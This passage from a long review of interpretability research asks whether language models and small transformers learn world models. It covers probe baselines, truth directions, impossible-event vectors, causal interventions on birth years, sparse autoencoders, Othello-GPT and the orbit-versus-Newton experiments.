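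For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33. The published probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so they provide no good evidence that either model has a map of the city. Borough names and numbers in the place names could account for the result.

Letter sequences are also a fairly weak baseline. Barenholtz's article vectors, which used only co-occurrence, did nearly as well as the Llama-2 probes, although on a different set of places. A baseline that used co-occurrence would probably come much closer to the Llama-2 probes at the world scale too. That would weaken the claim that Llama-2 goes beyond word associations, but not the claim that it represents where places are.

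Garg's figures for true and false statements show that the value of a probe score as evidence depends heavily on the choice of test. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that models represent truth along a single direction. On most of their datasets, a classifier using only sequences of letters and words was near chance, but on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time. The answer can usually be predicted from the wording of these statements, because a claim that ninety-something is larger than another two-digit number, for example, is nearly always true. A high probe score on them is therefore almost worthless as evidence about the model.

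The same statements become useful when researchers train on one topic and test on another. Garg trained the surface classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. It scored 49 per cent, which is about chance. The published probes, trained and tested the same way, scored 97 per cent, or 94 per cent of the headroom. When the training statements were about cities and the test statements were negated translations, the surface classifier scored 50 per cent and the probes 96 to 99 per cent. No wording links the size of numbers to Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have picked up something closer to truth.

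Chen and colleagues used probes to read users' age, gender, education and social class from Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations did almost as well, at 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the result doesn't show whether the model represents its users.

Garg sets the ceiling for published language-model probes to 1 because the true ceiling is unknown, so U may be too low. Using better surface features to compute the floor would raise it and lower U further. The scores are most useful for ruling things out, as with New York.

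### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

A model trained on text reads a great deal of fantasy, and the unusual gets written about more than its share. It isn't obvious that such a model would separate what could happen from what couldn't. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested this with sentences of four kinds. The study, led from Brown University, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. Taking the example of someone chilling a drink, the four kinds are:

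- probable: using ice
- improbable: using snow
- impossible, because it breaks a law of nature: using fire
- inconceivable, because the words do not fit together in any possible world: using yesterday

The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor measure of whether the event described is possible, and the same is true of people's probability judgments. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found that people give impossible and inconceivable events essentially the same likelihood, close to zero, although they can tell the two apart. A model's probability for a sentence also depends on how common its words are, among many other things.

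Lepori and colleagues therefore examined the models' internal representations. They took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero* that differ in category but little else, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and inside a sigh (inconceivable). For each pair, they recorded the model's representation at the final full stop of each sentence and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs and called the result a modal difference vector. They made one for each of the six pairings of categories, choosing the best layer by cross-validation. To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence's representation lies along the vector and checked whether the two were in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. Because the vector is an average rather than a set of fitted weights, the probe has little capacity to learn the property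 itself.

They tried this on eleven open models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. Brown University's press release about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports roughly 85 per cent accuracy even for the hardest distinctions, such as improbable versus impossible.

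The tests on other datasets are more informative than that figure. The vectors came from events that break physical laws and from nonsense that treats an abstract thing as a concrete one, but they also worked on biological impossibilities and on nonsense in which a lifeless thing acts like a person. One dataset pairs "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The laptop bought the teacher". Both contain the same words, so any baseline that only counts words performs at chance. In another dataset, the nonsensical sentence uses the word that fits the topic better, such as research funded by a microscope, which is nonsense, versus research funded by a traveller, which is merely odd. The vectors worked on both datasets, while sentence probability worked on the first and failed systematically on the second.

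Models below two billion parameters gave mixed results. Sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did, so these models seem to have had no single direction that covered both kinds of nonsense. The distinctions appeared in much the same order with increasing model size, training and layer depth. Inconceivable sentences separated from the rest first, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble with this last distinction. The study did not probe untrained models, but the gradual improvement over OLMo-2's training partly compensates for the missing control, since an artefact of the architecture would have been there from the start.

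Expert labels don't show that people disagree about borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence along three of the vectors and used a regression on these three numbers to predict the share of people choosing each category. For each sentence, they fitted the regression to all the other sentences. They selected the examples below, which are from Gemma 2 9B. The examples show the share of adults who called an event possible and two predictions of that share.

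| Someone is about to ... | Adults | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The regression was fitted to human answers, so the model did not produce these percentages unaided. The vectors gave the regression three inputs and sentence probability gave it only one. But three random directions also fit worse than the vectors, so the number of inputs can't fully explain the difference.

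Lepori says in the press release that the models "have encoded something like the causal constraints of the real world". That claim goes somewhat further than the experiments support. A model could separate impossible from unlikely events by using many narrow associations, such as that people don't clean clouds, without encoding any general constraint. Lepori and colleagues suggest a suitable follow-up that would use sentences that each break a different physical principle, to find out which violations models treat as impossible.

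### Structures described in the prompt

A model could have absorbed all the knowledge discussed so far during training. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) instead gave models descriptions of randomly generated structures, which no model could have memorised. A prompt might state that the ball is left of the plane and below the shirt. Other prompts described family trees, metro maps, the order of mathematical variables, or who follows whom and who helps whom.

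Their probe multiplies the representation of each object by a matrix B, which places the objects as points in a smaller space. For objects i and j, with representations hᵢ and hⱼ, the difference between their points is

δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of δᵢⱼ should indicate how many relations separate the two objects, and its direction should indicate which relation holds. In the example, the ball could be at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). The ball is then at distance 1 from both the plane and the shirt. "Left of" points along one axis and "below" along the other. The plane and the shirt are two relations apart, but the distance between them is only 1.41. This mismatch doesn't affect the score, because the researchers use a rank correlation, which measures only whether the distances are in the right order.

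They tested each probe on 50 unseen structures, each described in 30 ways with the statements shuffled. Related objects tend to be near each other in the text, so they added a list of all the objects in a fixed order at the end of each description and read the representations there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layers gave the best results, with a correlation of about 0.80 for distances and 0.50 to 0.70 for types of relation. The same architecture with random weights scored close to zero. Scores rose with model size across the Pythia family (14 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and over the training of OLMo 7B.

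Two directly related objects always share a sentence, so a model that only tracked which objects appeared together would still get the distances partly right. The types of relation are harder to explain this way, although names give clues in family trees, where a parent called Amelia is probably a mother. The researchers think this is probably why type scores for family trees were fairly high even in early layers. They also asked Llama questions about 500 structures. Larger errors in the types went with lower scores for the correct answer, but larger errors in the distances did not, so the evidence that the model uses this code is better for the types than for the distances.

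The code transfers imperfectly. Rewording the relations ("rightward of" for "to the right of") lowered the scores a little, and new object names lowered them considerably. Adding two more objects cut the type scores for metro maps and social interactions by more than half. Metro maps and family trees don't fit into flat space, so this kind of probe can at best capture them piece by piece.

### Changing a representation on purpose

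Causal interventions, which test whether a model uses what a probe can read, take several forms. While the model is running, researchers can add a direction to a representation (steering), remove a component (ablation), or replace the component along one direction with the value from another input. If v is a direction of length 1, the replacement is

new a = a + [(v · a′) − (v · a)] v

where a comes from the input the model is processing and a′ from the other one. Suppose the first prompt names someone born in the 1920s and the second someone born in the 1980s. If the model reads birth years along v, its answer about the first person should move to the 1980s.

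Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this in Llama-2-7B for 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They compared three ways of choosing v. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that predict the birth year with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights. Distributed alignment search looks for the direction whose replacement changes the answer most accurately, regardless of how well that direction predicts the birth year.

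| Direction chosen by | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns are mean squared errors, the first on a scale where birth years have a variance of 1 and the second in squared decades. Replacement using the probe that read the birth year best had no effect on the answer; the error was 13.7 with or without it. Alignment search found a direction 85 degrees from that probe's direction and 26 degrees from the ridge direction.

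The explanation is a matter of simple regression. Split the representations into uncorrelated directions, and the weight that a probe gives to each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Take a direction that the model really uses, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year. Its weight is 0.25. Now take one that hardly varies, with a variance of 0.000001, and that has a covariance of 0.00001 with the birth year, about what chance would produce in 8,000 people. Its weight is 10. The probe is dominated by directions in which almost nothing happens. The best penalty in the experiment (λ = 10,000) adds 1.25 to each denominator, which lowers the first weight only to 0.19 and the second to 0.000008.

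Testing on unseen people would have revealed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38, against 0.28 for ridge. In a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, only an intervention could reveal it. The least-squares probe read the hidden state about ten times more accurately than ridge on held-out sequences, but intervening with it had no effect.

Even with the best direction, the answer typically missed the intended decade by about 2.5 decades (a squared error of 6.4), compared with 3.7 without intervention. The study covers one language model and one kind of fact, and its theory applies to quantities, whereas most probes sort inputs into categories. Emneby and colleagues mention an earlier warning that interventions can mislead when they push a representation to values that never occur naturally, because this may activate pathways the model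 does not normally use.

The modal difference vectors avoid the problem with quiet directions. Lepori and colleagues built each vector as the difference between the averages of two categories. When the categories are balanced, this is also the direction of covariance with the target, which a ridge probe approaches as its penalty grows. This doesn't guarantee that the model uses the vectors, and in the birth-year experiment too strong a penalty made the interventions worse again.

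Lepori and colleagues tried steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with their vectors. They wrote 30 openings and added a vector, multiplied by five, at every position while the model continued each one. For an opening about fixing a car, Gemma's unsteered continuation used a screwdriver. With the vector for inconceivable events, its continuations used a smile or a good team. On average, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to the continuations as the researchers steered from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. The effect was inconsistent. When they steered Llama towards inconceivable ways of hitting a ball, its continuations still used a hammer, a bat and a club. The researchers compared steering with no steering, but not with adding a random vector of the same size, which might also have produced strange text. They rightly call this evidence preliminary.

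Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama a question about a structure and added a relation's direction to the representation of the object that was the correct answer. Doing this in the middle layers made the correct answer more likely, and subtracting the direction made it less likely. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses something along these directions. A more demanding test would move an object to a new place in the represented layout and check whether all the answers change to match. Researchers have run a similar test on models trained on the board game Othello.

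### Features without labels

A probe can find only a property that somebody has labeled. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to discover what a model represents without choosing the properties in advance. The method addresses a problem that Beckmann and Queloz call a primary reason why models are so hard to interpret: a layer seems to represent many more features than it has units, by using overlapping directions, so a single unit takes part in many unrelated features. The overlap works because only a few features matter for any given text.

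A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the representations from one layer of a language model. It learns to convert each representation into a much longer list of numbers and to rebuild the original from that list. A penalty keeps nearly all the numbers at or near zero, so each input activates only a few. Researchers then name each number based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

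The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses came only when the bridge was present. The feature also affected the model's output. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

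The method has done poorly on some of the controls above. Features can fail on new data, split into several, or merge with others, and people can mislabel them. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable features from transformers with random weights. A feature with a plausible name is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept until someone has intervened on the feature.

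### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that models have a kind of understanding, which they divide into three tiers. Conceptual understanding means having a feature that connects the many ways a thing can appear. Understanding the state of the world means connecting features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can include tracking changes. Principled understanding means replacing a collection of facts with a rule that produces them.

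The evidence for the conceptual tier is good. The bridge feature responds across languages and to pictures, the truth direction transfers from numbers to Spanish vocabulary, and the vectors for impossible events transfer from physics to biology. The New York map and the user profiles were never tested for such transfer. The evidence that models use these representations is strong for the bridge feature but weak for the impossible-event vectors.

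Facts are a harder case. Llama-2 clearly has information about birth years, but changing the best single direction moved its answers only part of the way, so either several directions encode the link between person and year or the method misses some of it. Beckmann and Queloz rely on the Othello models as evidence that models can keep track of changes. The polar-probe study adds a modest parallel in ordinary language, where a model assembles relations it has just read about, as long as there aren't too many.

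None of the studies of text models above gives an example of the principled tier. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a one-layer network trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They describe a messier method for ordinary addition in a large model. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines one pathway that estimates the sum at about 92 with others that work out its final digits. Beckmann and Queloz call such pathways parallel mechanisms and expect them to be the norm. They argue that humans need simple principles because their working memory is small, but that a model with room for a thousand rough rules does not.

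This reply makes it reasonable to speak of understanding without simplicity, but it fits poorly with Beckmann and Queloz's own definition, which treats compressing many cases into one rule as a mark of the highest tier. The difference also affects how models behave. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms in which a model contains a circuit that follows the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions".

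## Models trained in artificial worlds with known rules

Llama-2's training data may contain thousands of sentences about where Paris is, and nobody can say exactly which facts such a model should have learned about most other things. Artificial worlds avoid both problems. Researchers write the rules of a game or a simulated solar system, generate the training data from those rules, and can calculate the true state at every step. They can also keep the state itself out of the data, so a model that encodes it must have inferred it.

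### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that researchers can test. It separates the world (w), the data that the network receives (x), the network's internal state at some layer (z) and its output (y):

x = α(w), z = f₁(x), y = f₂(z)

In a board game, w is the game as played, α is the procedure that writes down the moves, x is the list of moves, and f₁ and f₂ are the two halves of the network. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g for which

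g(z) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the contents of each square. In practice g is usually a linear probe. It has to be simple because, as with any probe, a flexible enough g could compute the board itself.

Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets the same description directly from the input x.
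- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function gets it from the output y. A network trained to report the board would fail this condition.
- It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs.

"Learned" has a narrower sense here than in "learned structure". Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough map, so Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that the map in Llama-2 is a learned world model. They also require the world model to be inside the network, so good behaviour isn't enough. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but few people would say it has a model of the game. The definition requires the network to encode only the state of the world, not the rules that change it.

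### A board inside a list of moves

Li had also led *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the study that made the board game Othello the standard test case. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Any line of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's discs changes colour. A move can therefore change discs placed much earlier, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

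The researchers trained a small transformer (the attention-based network that language models use), usually called Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. It had eight layers, representations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The best-known version learned from millions of artificial games made of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to imitate.

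The first probes were small neural networks, one per square, that classified the square as black, white or empty. They were wrong 26.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one. Linear probes did hardly better than chance, so the model at first seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which matters for the rules, rather than whether it is black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the error of linear probes fell below 10 per cent.

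The colour labels had failed because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe computes the score a·m + b·t + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights meets both conditions, even though m and t together determine the colour. Whether researchers find a world model with a probe can therefore depend on the categories they choose, even in a game with exact rules.

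When researchers changed the representation to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed too, which is causal evidence that the model uses the board. With the "mine" and "yours" directions, adding a vector was enough to change the moves. Othello-GPT therefore convincingly passes two of the four tests, since researchers can read the board out and the model uses it. The board also matches the true one closely, though not perfectly.

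Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven types of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. GPT-2 trained from scratch made illegal moves 49 per cent of the time after 2,000 artificial games, 27 per cent after 20,000, and 10 per cent after two million. The rate fell below 0.1 per cent only with the full set of almost 24 million games, as did the rates for the other six models. When asked for two moves in a row, the models trained on the full set had error rates of 3 to 6 per cent.

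Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether different models had learned the same thing. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's representations to another's and measured how similar the two sets became, with most scores between 72 and 97 per cent. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the probes. Agreement between two models seems to be weaker evidence than a match between either model and the true board, because two models that rely on the same shortcuts will also agree. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves in 24 to 38 per cent of positions from artificial games. The representations also came from the last layer, just before the prediction, where models that favour the same moves would look alike whether or not they represented the board in the same way.

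### One procedure or many small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reported that Othello-GPT appeared to compute the board using many independent decision rules, each concerned with a small part of it. One such rule might flip the discs on B4 and C4 when a player has just played A4 and D4 holds a matching disc. A programmer would instead write the flipping rule once and apply it in every direction from every square. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also had a compact procedure, but their best guess was that it had only the collection of rules.

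One reader replied that this may be close to the best that the architecture allows. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop over the squares within them, so it may need a separate copy of a rule for each square anyway. On this view, the collection of rules results more from the network's architecture than from a failure to understand the game.

The finding is also consistent with the probe results. The model still represents the board, though it computes it with hundreds of local rules, and the interventions show that later layers use this representation. But the model lacks a single rule that covers all the cases, which Beckmann and Queloz require for their highest tier of understanding. Local rules can also fail in rare positions that a general rule would handle. Li and colleagues accept that many networks probably combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics.

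Networks trained on games can learn more than the rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Othello-GPT never needed to look ahead, because it only had to continue random games, whereas Leela was trained to win.

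### Several rule sets in one model

Text comes from many sources that follow different rules, unlike the games in these experiments. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, took a step towards that by training the same small architecture on equal mixtures of two games. Besides ordinary Othello, they used three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a captured line change colour.
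- In DelFlank, captured discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

The models shared one internal representation of the board across games. Chawla and colleagues used the directions that a probe had found for one game to alter the model's internal board in the other. The predicted moves changed nearly as reliably as with the game's own probe, even for DelFlank, whose rules are very different.

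The directions for Iago at first looked unrelated to those for ordinary Othello, with a similarity of 0.03 (1 is identical). After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. However, two separate copies of the same structure, one for each vocabulary, would also match after a rotation. The swapped probes are better evidence that the model uses one board representation for both games.

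Sharing creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced the solution to a few components in the fourth and fifth of the eight layers. One of them responds specifically to squares that differ between the two games' boards. The researchers measured how much of the probability on moves legal in just one game went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering these components in one direction raised that share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering them in the other lowered it to 0.01. Steering a comparable component had no effect.

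With DelFlank, however, the model defaulted to ordinary Othello early and its representation of the DelFlank board deteriorated, because long sequences that are legal in both games almost never come from DelFlank. In the fifth layer, probes read the DelFlank board with 67 per cent accuracy, against 99 per cent for the Othello board. Which world models a network maintains therefore depends on how often they help it predict the training data. The experiments cover only pairs of games in equal proportions, at one model size.

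### What a model assumes when it learns something new

A probe can show that a model's representation encodes the board, but not whether the model would rely on it in a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by examining the model's inductive bias. They fine-tune a model on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the true state, then examine how it extends those examples to new inputs. A model that relies on the board should base its answers to the new inputs on the board as well.

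Their simplest world is a lattice, a line of five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each token moves right, moves left or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and record its answers on other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two measures:

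- *Respecting state* is how often the model gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state.
- *Distinguishing state* is one minus how often it gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to different states.

In symbols, if m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer and φ(x) is the true state,

respecting = P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

distinguishing = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

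Both scores are averages over the sets of labels, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither is enough alone; for example, a model that always answers 1 respects the state perfectly but can't distinguish one state from another.

The table gives the scores for five types of network trained to predict the next token, and for a transformer without that training. Unlike a transformer, the recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and the two Mamba models carry a running summary from token to token.

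| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All the trained networks chose legal moves over 99 per cent of the time in Othello and always in the lattice, but none scored near 1 on both measures. On Othello, the trained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and was worse at distinguishing different boards.

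Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states that allow the same next moves. In the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three tokens, while the ends allow only two. To predict legal tokens, a model must distinguish the ends from the other positions, but telling positions 2 and 3 apart doesn't directly improve its predictions. If so, models should confuse different states more often when the legal moves are the same. This happened in every network and both worlds. The Othello transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves matched and 0.63 when they didn't. A model fine-tuned to output the whole board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

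This fits the earlier Othello results better than it first appears. A representation can contain the board, the order of the moves and the list of legal replies, and fine-tuning may draw on any of these. The probes show that the board is present, and the interventions show that it affects the next move. The new measures test whether the model relies on the board first when it learns something else, and often it doesn't.

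It's less clear that the measures predict how well a model will do on useful tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the same networks to judge, for example, which colour held more squares. The pretrained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent, so the pretrained one had learned something about the board by predicting moves. They summarise each network's scores as the ratio respecting / (1 − distinguishing) and report that networks with better scores also learned such tasks better, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the reported sizes (0.96 for accuracy on a task about the edge squares), but the correlations are negative. Networks with higher ratios did worse, largely because of one outlier, the untrained RNN. The Othello scores are therefore better evidence about how models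 generalise from arbitrary labels than about how well they will transfer to useful tasks.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict the positions of planets also learns the force that explains their orbits. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to problems other than orbits.

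They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins, which served as tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens for 25 epochs. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 0.00004, compared with 0.04 for a baseline that repeats the last known position.

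The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers. Five samples of the answers produced five different formulas. Three of them were:

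- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer constructs a different law for each sample, but it is safer to conclude that its answers follow no recognisable law. All five samples came from one model's answers on the same set of test systems. If those answers were merely inaccurate, a search that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials would probably find a different strange formula each time.

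The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the transformer. In the main simulation, a planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so the model could not work out m₁ from positions alone. The researchers partly compensated by revealing two force values from every test system, and two other tests avoid the problem. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces for each planet separately, which removes the masses and leaves only the force's direction and how it weakens with distance. In the other test, two bodies of similar mass orbited each other, so their motion revealed the masses. The model failed both tests, so predicting orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen, did not give it a usable notion of force.

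### The reply and the people who chose the biases

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices in the set-up and change them one at a time, starting with the bins. Two neighbouring bins are almost the same place, but an untrained model treats their tokens as no more related than "maple" and "hammer". The model has to learn from the data that they are close, and Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. Linear probes on its token vectors recovered each coordinate with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances well, and it needs distances to calculate the force.

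In a simpler experiment with a point moving back and forth on a line, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. In this small example, a developer's choice about the form of the data can do as much harm as halving the amount of data.

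Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with coordinates given as ordinary numbers, so the model no longer had to learn the map. But small errors build up when the model predicts from its own predictions, and the predicted planet may fly off or fall into the sun. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the model to tolerate such errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, this model predicted better than the version with bins at every data size they tried.

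This model still didn't represent Newtonian forces precisely. When it could use 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The model seemed to work as Kepler did, fitting an ellipse and following it. When Liu and colleagues restricted it to the two latest positions, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

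The number two comes from the physics. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + Δt² a(rᵢ)

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the only other thing the model needs is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Fitting an ellipse to many points is no longer an option.

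Liu and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and general, which is true of the first two. Positions in space are continuous under any law of gravity, and noise helps many kinds of sequence model. The third change, a context of two, is human-defined structure in the architecture, because they chose it knowing that Newton's law needs exactly two positions. It is like the convolution that Sutton acknowledges in vision networks. Others have built in much more. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into it. A developer who judged models by their predictions would not have chosen the Newtonian version, since the long context gave lower errors.

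The reply also does not repeat Vafa and colleagues' main test. Liu and colleagues used probes to read out the force, but did not fine-tune the model to predict forces or intervene on the representation. By the formula above, the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the output, so any model that predicts well from two positions comes close to containing it. It is doubtful that such a world model counts as emergent under Li and colleagues' conditions. The simulation was also easier, with a single planet, one time step and the same strength of gravity throughout. Still, the experiments show that the failure was not a general limit of transformers, and that a single design choice can change which world model a network learns.

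### From small worlds to broad text

Othello-GPT shows that training a model to predict the next token can produce a representation of the state behind the tokens. The orbit model shows that sufficiently good prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law. Neither result establishes how often models trained on broad text do one or the other. Each small model learned from examples that all followed one set of rules, and had more data about its tiny world than the internet holds about most subjects, whereas ordinary text is full of mistakes, fiction and disagreement. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models, which operate only in some contexts, may be the most that researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

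Training on broad text may also help a model less than expected with a new artificial world. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments with 200,000 artificial games, all seven types of model made more illegal moves if they had first trained on language. Newton's law, by contrast, appears many times in the text used to train large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about whether these models could use the law when its relevance was clear. It also included no models from 2026.

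Some researchers study known rules in ordinary language. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, built a dataset of sentences from linguistic transformations, so they knew the abstract structure behind each example. As models learned this structure, they also tended to do better at complex reasoning tasks, though more training could improve both without one causing the other. The models were still limited in combining what they had learned into new structures at test time, which suggests that in language, as in Othello, a model can learn a structure from examples without being able to use it freely.

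## Comparing model concepts with human concepts and knowledge bases

No rule determines whether a rug is furniture in the way that Othello's rules determine the correct board, so researchers judge a model's everyday categories against people's. They compare the model with a human-written knowledge base, answers from psychology experiments, and sometimes brain scans. The results conflict, largely because researchers extract concepts from the model in different ways.

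### Wikidata and three psychological tasks

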